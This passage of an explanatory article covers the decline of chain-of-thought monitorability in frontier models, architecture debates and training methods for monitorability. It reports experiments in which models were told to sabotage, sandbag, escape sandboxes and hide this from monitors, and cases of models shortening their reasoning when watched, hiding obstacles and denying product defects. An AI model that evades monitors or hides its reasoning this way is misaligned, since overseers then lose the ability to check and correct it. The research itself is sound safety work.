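Poor control over lowercase letters is also indirect evidence about deception. A rule about lowercase letters applies to every word, whereas a model may be able to hide a plan by leaving out a single thought. But Haskins and colleagues found that models with more control became harder to catch after reading about a monitor, which suggests that the test captures something relevant. OpenAI itself warned that CoT-Control covers only a few kinds of control and might overestimate or underestimate the danger.

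OpenAI did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low as models improved, so it began publishing them with each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March. By September, the reassuring trend had reversed with GPT-6 Astra.

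## Why did monitorability fall in OpenAI's models in late 2026?

GPT-6 Astra is the hardest test so far of the choice hypothesis, because monitorability fell even though OpenAI has tried to avoid supervising the reasoning text since its first reasoning model. OpenAI also measures monitorability and publishes the results, as Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, lists the decline among the seven most important points about the launch. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its CoT.

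### What the monitors caught

OpenAI first tested Astra without pushing it to hide anything, using the three kinds of evaluation from *Monitoring Monitorability* and a few newer ones. It scored the evaluations with g-mean² and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both models.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrows when the reasoning is long |
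| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most output lengths, including the very longest |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, so Astra's chain of thought remained useful. In half of the comparison, Sol was reading its own reasoning, which may have made that half easier.

Only part of the improvement in action-only monitoring is real. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, and on one set of science questions, Astra acknowledged the inserted influence in its final answers more often than Sol did. But in a test where both models secretly leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid the leaks less skilfully. In two other tests, the difference arose mainly because the monitor misjudged Sol.

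Reasoning-only monitoring got worse mostly because Astra writes down less of its reasoning, rather than because it writes misleading things. At the medium thinking setting, its CoTs were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and it scored lower in almost every test. When OpenAI compared long CoTs of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests. This second comparison is better evidence of the cause, but the first better reflects what a monitor will face in practice, because people who run Astra at a given setting get the shorter CoTs.

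In two tests, however, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. One used the health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers over many attempts, but each CoT gave medical reasons that looked independent of it. This resembles the diagnosis problems of Bürger and colleagues. A longer CoT doesn't help much here, because it can contain more of the same reasons.

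### Control over the reasoning text

The largest change was in CoT controllability. Longer CoTs are harder to control, so OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length. When the CoT ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed the instruction about its reasoning only 1.7% of the time. Sol managed 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three question sets and for all eight types of instruction.

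*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Lee, He and colleagues) found in March that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. The conditions differ, but Astra now seems to control its reasoning about as well as Sonnet 4.5 controlled its answers.

In one example, OpenAI asked which official was nicknamed the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything except the question. The two older models discussed the odd instruction and then the answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. It could do this only because it could recall the name without reasoning in writing. A test of control is therefore partly a test of no-CoT capability, which may help explain why OpenAI found that control and no-CoT capability had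 risen together.

Astra's control also rose during RL. In earlier models it had fallen, which had been one of the more reassuring findings about ordinary training. OpenAI was still investigating the reversal when it released Astra.

### More capability with nothing written

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to Astra before release, and AISI estimated the model's no-CoT time horizon. This is how long people take to solve problems that a model solves 50% of the time without writing out its reasoning. On competition mathematics, the estimate was 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.9 minutes for Astra, almost nine times as long.

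AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the figure, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training and remembered the answers. But the figure is not the only evidence for the direction of the change. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more kinds of task with its reasoning switched off, including tasks that require an immediate number, with no room for working in the answer. However, the ability to do half an hour of competition mathematics doesn't imply the ability to do half an hour of sabotage planning, which may require quite different skills.

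If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor of its reasoning and actions has only the actions to check. OpenAI said it had no plans to offer Astra to customers with reasoning switched off, but the model could still leave its CoT empty when reasoning is on.

AISI obtained a higher controllability score than OpenAI (93%, against 48% for Sol) and also found that control weakened over long stretches of reasoning. It could usually understand Astra's reasoning but described the style as compressed, with more unclear phrases. Comparing token counts may therefore miss a difference, because Astra can fit more work into the same number of tokens. AISI had little time, could not finish its tests of Astra as an agent, and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

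### When the model had a reason to hide

In tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out forbidden side tasks, or to do badly on purpose, and to hide this from a monitor. Against monitors that read only the reasoning, Astra succeeded far more often than Sol, especially when it reasoned only briefly. When it reasoned for longer, it was more likely to slip and mention the side task. Monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all attempts at sabotage and all attempts to escape a restricted environment.

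Sandbagging was much harder to catch, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as a mistake. When OpenAI told the models to hide their sandbagging on a set of multiple-choice questions, a chain-of-thought monitor caught nearly every case in Sol but about one in ten in Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging in Astra.

In most of these tests Astra was following an order to hide, but some evidence suggests that it also hides unprompted. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to evade the monitor. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. But in the sandbagging test, merely mentioning a monitor made no difference.

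OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed. It asked the model to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming job, choosing problems too difficult for Astra to solve without a CoT. A monitor with access to everything detected the secret work every time. OpenAI inferred from this that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning.

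That inference is probably too optimistic. Mathematics has nothing to do with the programming job, so any mathematical working in the CoT reveals that the model is doing something else. A model that wanted to sabotage the program could write out the reasoning that sabotage shares with honest work, such as how the files fit together, and leave out only its purpose. It would still need a CoT for the task, but the CoT wouldn't have to reveal the sabotage. This is the situation in Bürger and colleagues' level 1, where monitoring failed.

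### The three causes Pachocki gives

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called CoT monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking what its models have learned (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, so developers have to examine what each model has learned. Pachocki acknowledges that rewarding only outcomes doesn't make a model write down tendencies it can act on without a CoT. But it does let developers observe whatever the model gains by reasoning.

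He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between the text it grades and the text it leaves alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
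- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The blurred line is a case of indirect optimization pressure. It comes from training models to be useful as agents, so a developer can't remove it as easily as a penalty on bad thoughts, but it still results from the developer's training. The capability hypothesis predicts the effect of better pretraining. The models' growing skill at manipulating their reasoning describes the problem more than it explains it, since something must have taught them to do it. Pachocki thinks the difficulties are "not necessarily insurmountable" but expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring.

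### Which stages of training are responsible?

In November, OpenAI published a study that traces the change to particular stages. Pachocki was one of its supervisors, and Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 position paper, worked on it while at OpenAI. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data (training text written by other models). It measures two proxies, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, rather than monitorability itself.

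Each influence mainly affected one proxy. Models built on a better pretrained model, as measured by perplexity, could do more without a CoT, as could models with certain architectural changes. RL and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

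The four influences count against the choice hypothesis to different degrees. A developer can decline a change of architecture, filter out model-generated text or alter the tasks used in RL. But lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, and a developer couldn't forgo it without losing much of the progress.

RL can increase controllability, but it can also reduce it, as it did in the OLMo model trained on mathematics. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards. Unlike training on mathematics, training an agent to communicate well with people encourages it to follow instructions about style, and the habit may spread to its reasoning.

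It is also uncertain how much the proxies reveal about actual monitoring. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were not more successful at evading monitors. Haskins and colleagues had found a strong correlation between the two across eight models, though those models had first read documents about a monitor. A model may be able to disguise its reasoning without being inclined to, and a test that gives it no motive would detect only the inclination.

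The magazine also links the loss of transparency to efforts to save computation, as well as to growing capability. Using fewer tokens per answer saves computation but leaves the monitor less to read, and short CoTs account for most of Astra's decline in monitorability.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text that it has not seen before. Developers usually report its logarithm. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, this is

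$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI disclosed in late 2026 that GPT-4's pretrained model scored about 0.91 on the company's main evaluation set, and that a model scoring about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the older model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and the newer one about 47%.

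The last few points are probably the hardest to gain, so even a small improvement can matter. GPT-4 could already predict much of the easy text, such as common phrases. The harder text includes places where a writer has skipped the working. To predict what follows "264 + 964 =" in a document, a model has to do the addition in a single forward pass, because the document does not show the working. Pretraining therefore directly rewards computation that isn't written out, and a model with lower perplexity has presumably learned to do more of it.

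The evidence fits this explanation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong user's December compilation of results, found that the perplexity of pretrained models correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of the finished models built on them. Changes in architecture can add to the effect, and one reportedly did in Astra, though how much is disputed. The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nearly everything about successive models improves with time, but OpenAI's study supports the same explanation.

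The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved steeply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. GPT-5.2 was still far more capable than GPT-4, mainly because OpenAI had learned to train models to reason.

So capability can grow in two ways, which may have opposite effects on monitoring. Teaching a model to use a CoT makes it more capable by having it write out more of its reasoning. Improving the pretrained model lets it do more before it writes anything. For a few years most of OpenAI's progress came from better use of the CoT, which helps monitors, and in 2026 pretraining caught up. On this account the capability hypothesis is too broad, because better pretraining, rather than capability in general, removes the need to write.

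The sudden change in the scores may be partly an artefact. thezvi notes that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluation set is small. Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. But Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and it tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's evaluation set. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the score of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If perplexity determines the no-CoT time horizon, reasoning models built on MAI-2 should have a horizon near Sol's 3.6 minutes, even though another company trained them.

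### GPT-6.2 and the wider trend

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not reverse the decline. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions still caught the attempts at sabotage and escape that OpenAI tested.

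Some doubt is cast on that reassurance by an AISI experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security setting. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.

A plausible reason is that the model's reasoning gave innocent explanations for violations, which led the monitor to miss them. This happened in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, when the model presented a forbidden change as part of a permitted test and a monitor with full access let it through. But OpenAI did not explain the AISI result or say how many records it covers. Missed violations alone also don't show whether the monitor got worse at distinguishing violations from permitted behavior. If it raised fewer false alarms too, it may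 only have become more lenient.

AISI suspects that models from the same family share blind spots. It could not check this with another company's monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI said that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real coding work. A model that suspects a test may write more carefully or more candidly, so monitorability scores from tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

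In December, AISI published its own review of the trend, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It reports from pre-deployment tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI had predicted this kind of erosion in May, four months before Astra, which makes the result more informative than an explanation found afterwards. However, a forecast that monitorability will fall doesn't identify the cause.

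### What each explanation predicts

If better pretraining alone explains the decline, any developer whose pretrained models reach the same perplexity should see a similar decline, whatever it rewards in RL. Monitorability should fall most on tasks that the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and longer reasoning should restore much of it. Astra fits this fairly well. Its CoTs are short, monitorability mostly recovers when they are longer, and it couldn't hide mathematics that it needed to write out. But pretraining ends before RL begins, so better pretraining alone doesn't explain why Astra's control over its text rose during RL. At most, it might have made that control easier to learn.

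Indirect pressure that OpenAI failed to notice could explain the rise in control. If it does, control should grow most in training runs with many supervised messages, and keeping those messages separate from the reasoning should undo the rise. OpenAI's assurance covers only direct pressure on the CoT, so it doesn't rule this out. Developers can miss even direct pressure, as OpenAI did when it accidentally graded the reasoning of some earlier models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm removed about 80% of the concern.

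AISI's finding that Astra's reasoning was compressed fits this explanation less well, because reasoning that had absorbed the habits of messages to people should be clear and well written. Pressure to save tokens would explain the compression better. If that pressure is the cause, monitorability should improve if OpenAI trained the same model with a looser token limit.

The most specific explanation is that the models learned to reveal less from training data about monitoring. By late 2026 the internet contained a lot of text about AI companies reading their models' reasoning, and Haskins and colleagues had shown that such text can have this effect. If this happened to Astra, its reasoning should shrink mainly when the context suggests that someone is reading it and the reasoning would be incriminating. Removing those documents from pretraining should make the reasoning more revealing again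 without making Astra less capable. The decoy-system test fits the first prediction, but the sandbagging test does not, because mentioning the monitor made no difference. Documents about monitoring also would not teach a model to alternate capital and small letters or to solve harder mathematics without written reasoning, so they explain at most part of how Astra uses abilities it acquired in some other way.

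The most likely explanation is therefore that better pretraining, perhaps helped by the architecture, reduced Astra's need to write out its reasoning, while RL and training data gave it more control over what it did write. This counts against the optimistic form of the choice hypothesis, which holds that reasoning will stay informative if developers refrain from grading it. It doesn't show that developers' choices no longer matter. OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs. If it succeeds, monitors could place somewhat more trust in what the next model writes, but that model would still be able to do perhaps half an hour's mathematics without writing anything, though the exact figure is uncertain.

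## How much depends on the architecture?

A better-trained model does more in the computation between one written token and the next, but the architecture limits how long that computation can be. In a standard transformer, it is one pass through the layers. If developers make a model repeat some layers, or let it carry activations over from one token to the next, it can do much more before it has to write anything down.

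### Counting the steps between tokens

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in a computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Opaque serial depth counts only the steps between readable tokens. Researchers measure it in elementary operations, but counting layers is enough to show the idea.

A hypothetical model with 100 layers can do 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token, or 200 if it runs the same layers twice. Over 1,000 written tokens, those totals rise to 100,000 and 200,000.

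| Invented model | Steps before a readable token | Total steps over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers | 100 | 100,000 |
| 100 layers, looped twice | 200 | 200,000 |
| 100 layers, looped 1,000 times | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

If a plan for sabotage takes 20,000 sequential steps to work out, the ordinary model has to write about 200 tokens to finish it, and the model with two loops has to write about 100. The monitor has less to read from the looped model, but neither model can finish the plan without writing. A model with 200 loops could work out the whole plan before its first word, so it would no longer have to write out its reasoning, though it might still do so by default.

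Even a second loop matters for tasks near the limit. The ordinary model would have to write out some of its reasoning to complete a 150-step task, but the looped model would not.

### Recurrent depth and latent reasoning

Academics have studied looped transformers since 2023. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presented a language model that repeats a block of its layers, and can repeat it more often when a problem needs more computation. Each loop takes the previous loop's output as its input, and the model produces a token only after the last loop. The model had 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. The design also allows such a model to write a CoT.

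COCONUT, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, is an example of fully latent reasoning, in which activations replace the written token as the input to the next step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if nobody can read those activations, the total opaque depth is the opaque depth of an ordinary forward pass multiplied by the number of latent steps. The invented 100-layer model could then do 100,000 steps without any text.

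A newer design keeps the text but adds a second channel. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes an ordinary token at each step, combines it with the activations from the top layer, and feeds the result back to the bottom layer. The second channel can carry far more information than the text. The smallest Gemma 3 model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed chooses among 262,144 tokens, so each choice conveys at most 18 bits. Its activations at one layer are 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, which is 1,024 times as many bits.

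Wang and colleagues correctly point out that their design doesn't meaningfully increase the total depth of computation in writing an answer, but a monitor depends on how often that computation has to pass through the text. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, the total depth is 100,000 steps in both an ordinary transformer and a full-bandwidth one. The opaque depth, which is the longest stretch of computation without a readable token, is only 100 steps in the ordinary transformer. It is 100,000 in the full-bandwidth transformer, because a chain of computation can run through the activations from the first token to the last. The text might still look like a normal CoT, with no indication of how much work happened outside it.

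### What depth measurements can show

Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable only if the model learned it from human text or similar material and nobody has since turned it into a code for something else, such as activations. For a standard transformer, the depth in elementary operations is roughly

$$L\,(4\log_2 D + \log_2 T + 17),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the list of activations and $T$ the number of tokens in the text. With 100 layers, 8,192 activations and about a million tokens, this comes to 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Looping the whole model twice roughly doubles the figure, whereas doubling the width adds only 400.

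No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by this measure. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running a model's layers twice can therefore add as much depth as several years of ordinary scaling.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text all at once and revises it over several rounds, passing both words and lists of numbers from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret what is passed between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

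Depth can also overstate what a model can do. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 200 operations per layer come from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the resulting high score to a flaw in their definition of depth, since such a routine can't carry out a hidden plan.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. According to its source, the technique improved performance but would make less of the thinking visible in Astra and similar models. The site also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

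Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Gizmodo reported. He had just led Redwood's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online AI library. The investigators had relied heavily on the models' CoTs. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, did not know whether Astra itself would be much harder to monitor. According to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, he feared that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy monitorability altogether.

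Pachocki replied the next day. He wrote that the computational depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitorability was getting worse, but said the reasons didn't depend on architecture. He called the reporting confused, though he did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth.

Some of the alarm came from misunderstanding the technique. Repeating layers doesn't suppress the CoT, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explained. It adds computation before each token, and a larger model does the same. In the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) mistakenly described the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, wrote after Pachocki's reply that the increase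 in depth seemed minor.

Greenblatt still wanted to know whether the low depth was only a setting. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an overview written the day after the report, quotes him comparing it to a dial that OpenAI could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer's depth can't be increased so easily, because any added layers need training. A looped model may be able to use more loops after a little further training, or without any, as Geiping and colleagues' model did.

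It is unclear whether this would work in a frontier model. The overview reports that loop counts have fallen as looped models have grown, from an average of 32 in Geiping and colleagues' model to two in Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters. However, the overview's author had an AI model summarise this literature and had not read most of the papers. If more than two loops are not worthwhile at large scale, Greenblatt's dial has little range.

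By the day of the release, he was also worried about what Astra could already do. He wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

### How much could a factor of two matter?

Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, from 2023, rather than with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol 70 and Astra 190, Pachocki's statement would be correct, but Astra would be 2.7 times as deep as its predecessor. These numbers are invented, but Sheffield and colleagues, including Greenblatt, think an increase of two or three times is possible.

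An increase of that size could have a large effect. The overview cites research on no-CoT time horizons in which multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubled the horizon. If the same held for Astra, a depth 2.3 times Sol's would account for the almost ninefold rise in AISI's estimate. The match may well be a coincidence. The overview's author, who worked on that research, isn't confident in the 1.3 figure, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. AISI's estimate may also be too high because of contamination.

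Evading a monitor seems to require a much larger increase in the number of layers. A rough calculation by Joey Yudelson suggests that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage.

OpenAI said it was confident that changes in architecture had not caused the fall in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think greater depth may have contributed significantly. OpenAI's own November study found that certain architectural changes are associated with greater capability without a CoT, so architecture could plausibly have contributed. But greater depth doesn't obviously explain why Astra's control over its reasoning rose during RL. OpenAI could measure the contribution directly by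 training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that such limits on depth offer much protection. Experts in circuit complexity told him that a limit in the hundreds is too high to rule out much. Existing transformers have about that many layers, so his objection applies to them too. Depth is still useful for comparing designs, but low depth does not prove that a model has to write down a dangerous plan.

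### Why the choice is hard to keep

Developers choose the architecture, and a company that avoids loops and latent feedback can still improve its models in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prefer architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning, all else equal, until interpretability offers similar insight. This supports the choice hypothesis, at least for the part of the problem that comes from depth.

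But all else may not be equal, because a looped model can do some of the work of a deeper one without storing more parameters. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. However, researchers had long found that adding parameters helped more than adding loops for the same amount of computing power. Loopie's developers say they have overcome this disadvantage.

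Developers may find latent feedback even more tempting. Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while the feedback added less than 1% to the computation for each token. Developers can train a model in the ordinary way for the first three quarters of the run and then add the feedback, although the last quarter costs more. The models also often wrote shorter reasoning, which saves money but leaves a monitor less to read. These experiments don't show whether the gains would hold in a frontier model. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the design by letting layers throughout the model read activations from the previous token.

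If the gain did hold, a company that kept to ordinary transformers might need 50% more text to match a rival that didn't. The rival would keep the savings, but the public would share the risk from a model that nobody could monitor well. Companies also keep their architectures secret, so none of them can easily check whether the others are still using ordinary transformers, and a false rumour could be enough to make one switch.

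Pachocki said he had replied to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. To make restraint easier to verify, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish the depth of their models and have outsiders check it.

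## Can a model be trained to be more monitorable?

A developer that keeps an ordinary transformer still has to decide how to treat its chain of thought in training. Since 2025, the usual advice has been not to reward or penalize it directly. On this view, the reasoning is informative because training rewarded only what helped the answer, and rewarding anything else could make it less informative. Some researchers now argue that monitorability is a trait like helpfulness, and that developers who want it should train for it. Both of these opposing positions fit the choice hypothesis.

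### The case for leaving the text alone

OpenAI argues that when a developer rewards only results, training in effect searches for the CoTs most useful for reaching a high-scoring answer and gives the model no incentive to disguise them. The developer gives up whatever it might have gained by penalising bad reasoning, a loss that Baker's team called a monitorability tax in *CoT Monitoring*.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that unfaithful CoTs occur mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need one. On hard tasks, the relevant information has to be in the text, but people can read it only as long as the model keeps using natural language, a tendency it learned in pretraining that developers can preserve or damage.

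Rohin Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan have also proposed tracking how much computation a model can do without producing steps that a person can understand, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google DeepMind lancia il DeepMind Institute sull’AGI*. The more a model can do in this way, the harder it is to control. This measure is of little help in deciding how to train the wording of the chain of thought. Shah's team doesn't rule out training the wording, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* sets out the team's framework for working out which rewards are safe.

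The weak point of the argument is the inference that text useful to the model is also informative to a reader. Puduppully and colleagues trained some of their small arithmetic models on solutions copied from unrelated problems. These models wrote out a solution to a different problem before answering the one they were given, and were right 82% of the time on problems of the lengths used in training. A model that wrote no solution was right 88% of the time, so writing the unrelated solutions did not improve accuracy.

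The scrambled solutions from the same study are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they helped the models even though nobody could have read them. But those models learned to write scrambled text by imitation and had no pretraining on ordinary language. A large model starts RL with a strong tendency to write readable English, and it is unclear how long that tendency lasts.

Drori, Marks and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that penalties on the output can change the CoT. They gave two reasons for the effect and introduced a mitigation for each. A developer who never grades the reasoning may still need measures like these to keep other rewards from affecting it.

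### Rewarding a CoT that predicts the output

Attempts to make reasoning more faithful go back to at least 2023, when Anthropic researchers had models split questions into subquestions. In the stricter version, called factored decomposition, the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, so a misleading cue in the original prompt could not influence every step. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that such cues reduced accuracy less under this method. But factored decomposition was the least accurate of the methods that had the model write out its reasoning. The researchers had very low confidence that this lower accuracy would generalise. They changed only the prompts, and expected training a model for faithfulness to work better.

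The strongest evidence that such training can work is *Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026. Anwar and colleagues start by observing that a model learns to write a CoT that helps it produce a good output, while a monitor uses the CoT to predict something about that output. Ordinary training doesn't reward the model for preserving details that matter only to the monitor.

The most obvious way to make a model more monitorable is to reward it when a monitor reads it correctly. Anwar and colleagues note that MacDermott and others had earlier found only limited and inconsistent gains from this, perhaps because a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little guidance about what to change. The developer also has to know in advance which misbehaviour to look for.

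Their method rewards a CoT for being informative about the output, whatever the output is. The quantity is called mutual information, and here it measures how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model makes $n$ attempts at a prompt $x$. Attempt $i$ has a CoT $z_i$ and an output $o_i$ that is $|o_i|$ tokens long, and its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right].$$

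The first term is high if the output was likely given its own CoT. The second term subtracts how likely the same output was, on average, given the CoTs from all the attempts.

Suppose the agent with the Roman numeral function makes four attempts, hardcoding the answers in two and writing the subtraction rule in the other two. For simplicity, each kind of program counts as a single output. If the agent states its plan in every CoT, the hardcoded program might have a probability of 0.9 after the two CoTs with a plan to hardcode and 0.1 after the other two. The average is 0.5, so the reward for a hardcoding attempt is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59, before division by length. If all four CoTs contain only "I'll fix the function", the program is equally likely after each of them and the reward is 0.

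A few very informative CoTs could raise the average while others stayed empty. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the reward so that it doesn't increase when the most informative quarter of attempts become more informative. This directs training toward the least informative CoTs. On three sets of exam and competition questions, the capped reward gave better results than the plain average in every comparison.

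The agent could earn the same 0.59 with a private code, writing "Plan A" before it hardcodes and "Plan B" before it writes the rule. To discourage this, a second term penalises outputs that the original model would have been unlikely to write after the same CoT. The original model would not reliably hardcode after reading "Plan A", so the term would penalise the code. It does not penalise the model for changing the CoT itself.

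### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues first repaired a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to shorten its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost score for legibility and coverage while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered 42% on a broader set of exam questions and only 24% on competition mathematics, neither of which was in the repair training. The shortening had also cut the model's accuracy on the competition problems from 78% to 59%, and the repair raised it to 64%.

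The second was the 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to write code that passed only the visible tests and to hide this from a monitor.

| | Before repair | Reward with the penalty on private codes | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Answers that were correct | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Hacks the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
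| Other answers the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

With both terms, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. The model trained with the reward alone would score higher on OpenAI's g-mean² (roughly 0.44 against 0.36), but it solved fewer than half as many problems and set off five times as many false alarms.

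For the third test, Anwar and colleagues recreated the customer-support model of Haskins and colleagues, which had been trained on documents about a monitor. The model flatly denied known product defects in 55.6% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases and the monitor caught 93.1% of them. Undetected denials therefore fell from about a third of cases to under 2%. The denial rate varied a good deal between training runs, but the rise in detection did not. Anwar and colleagues also tried and failed to create the damaged model from two other open models. One learned to deceive customers but not to obfuscate, and the other didn't learn to deceive them.

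### Gains without prior damage

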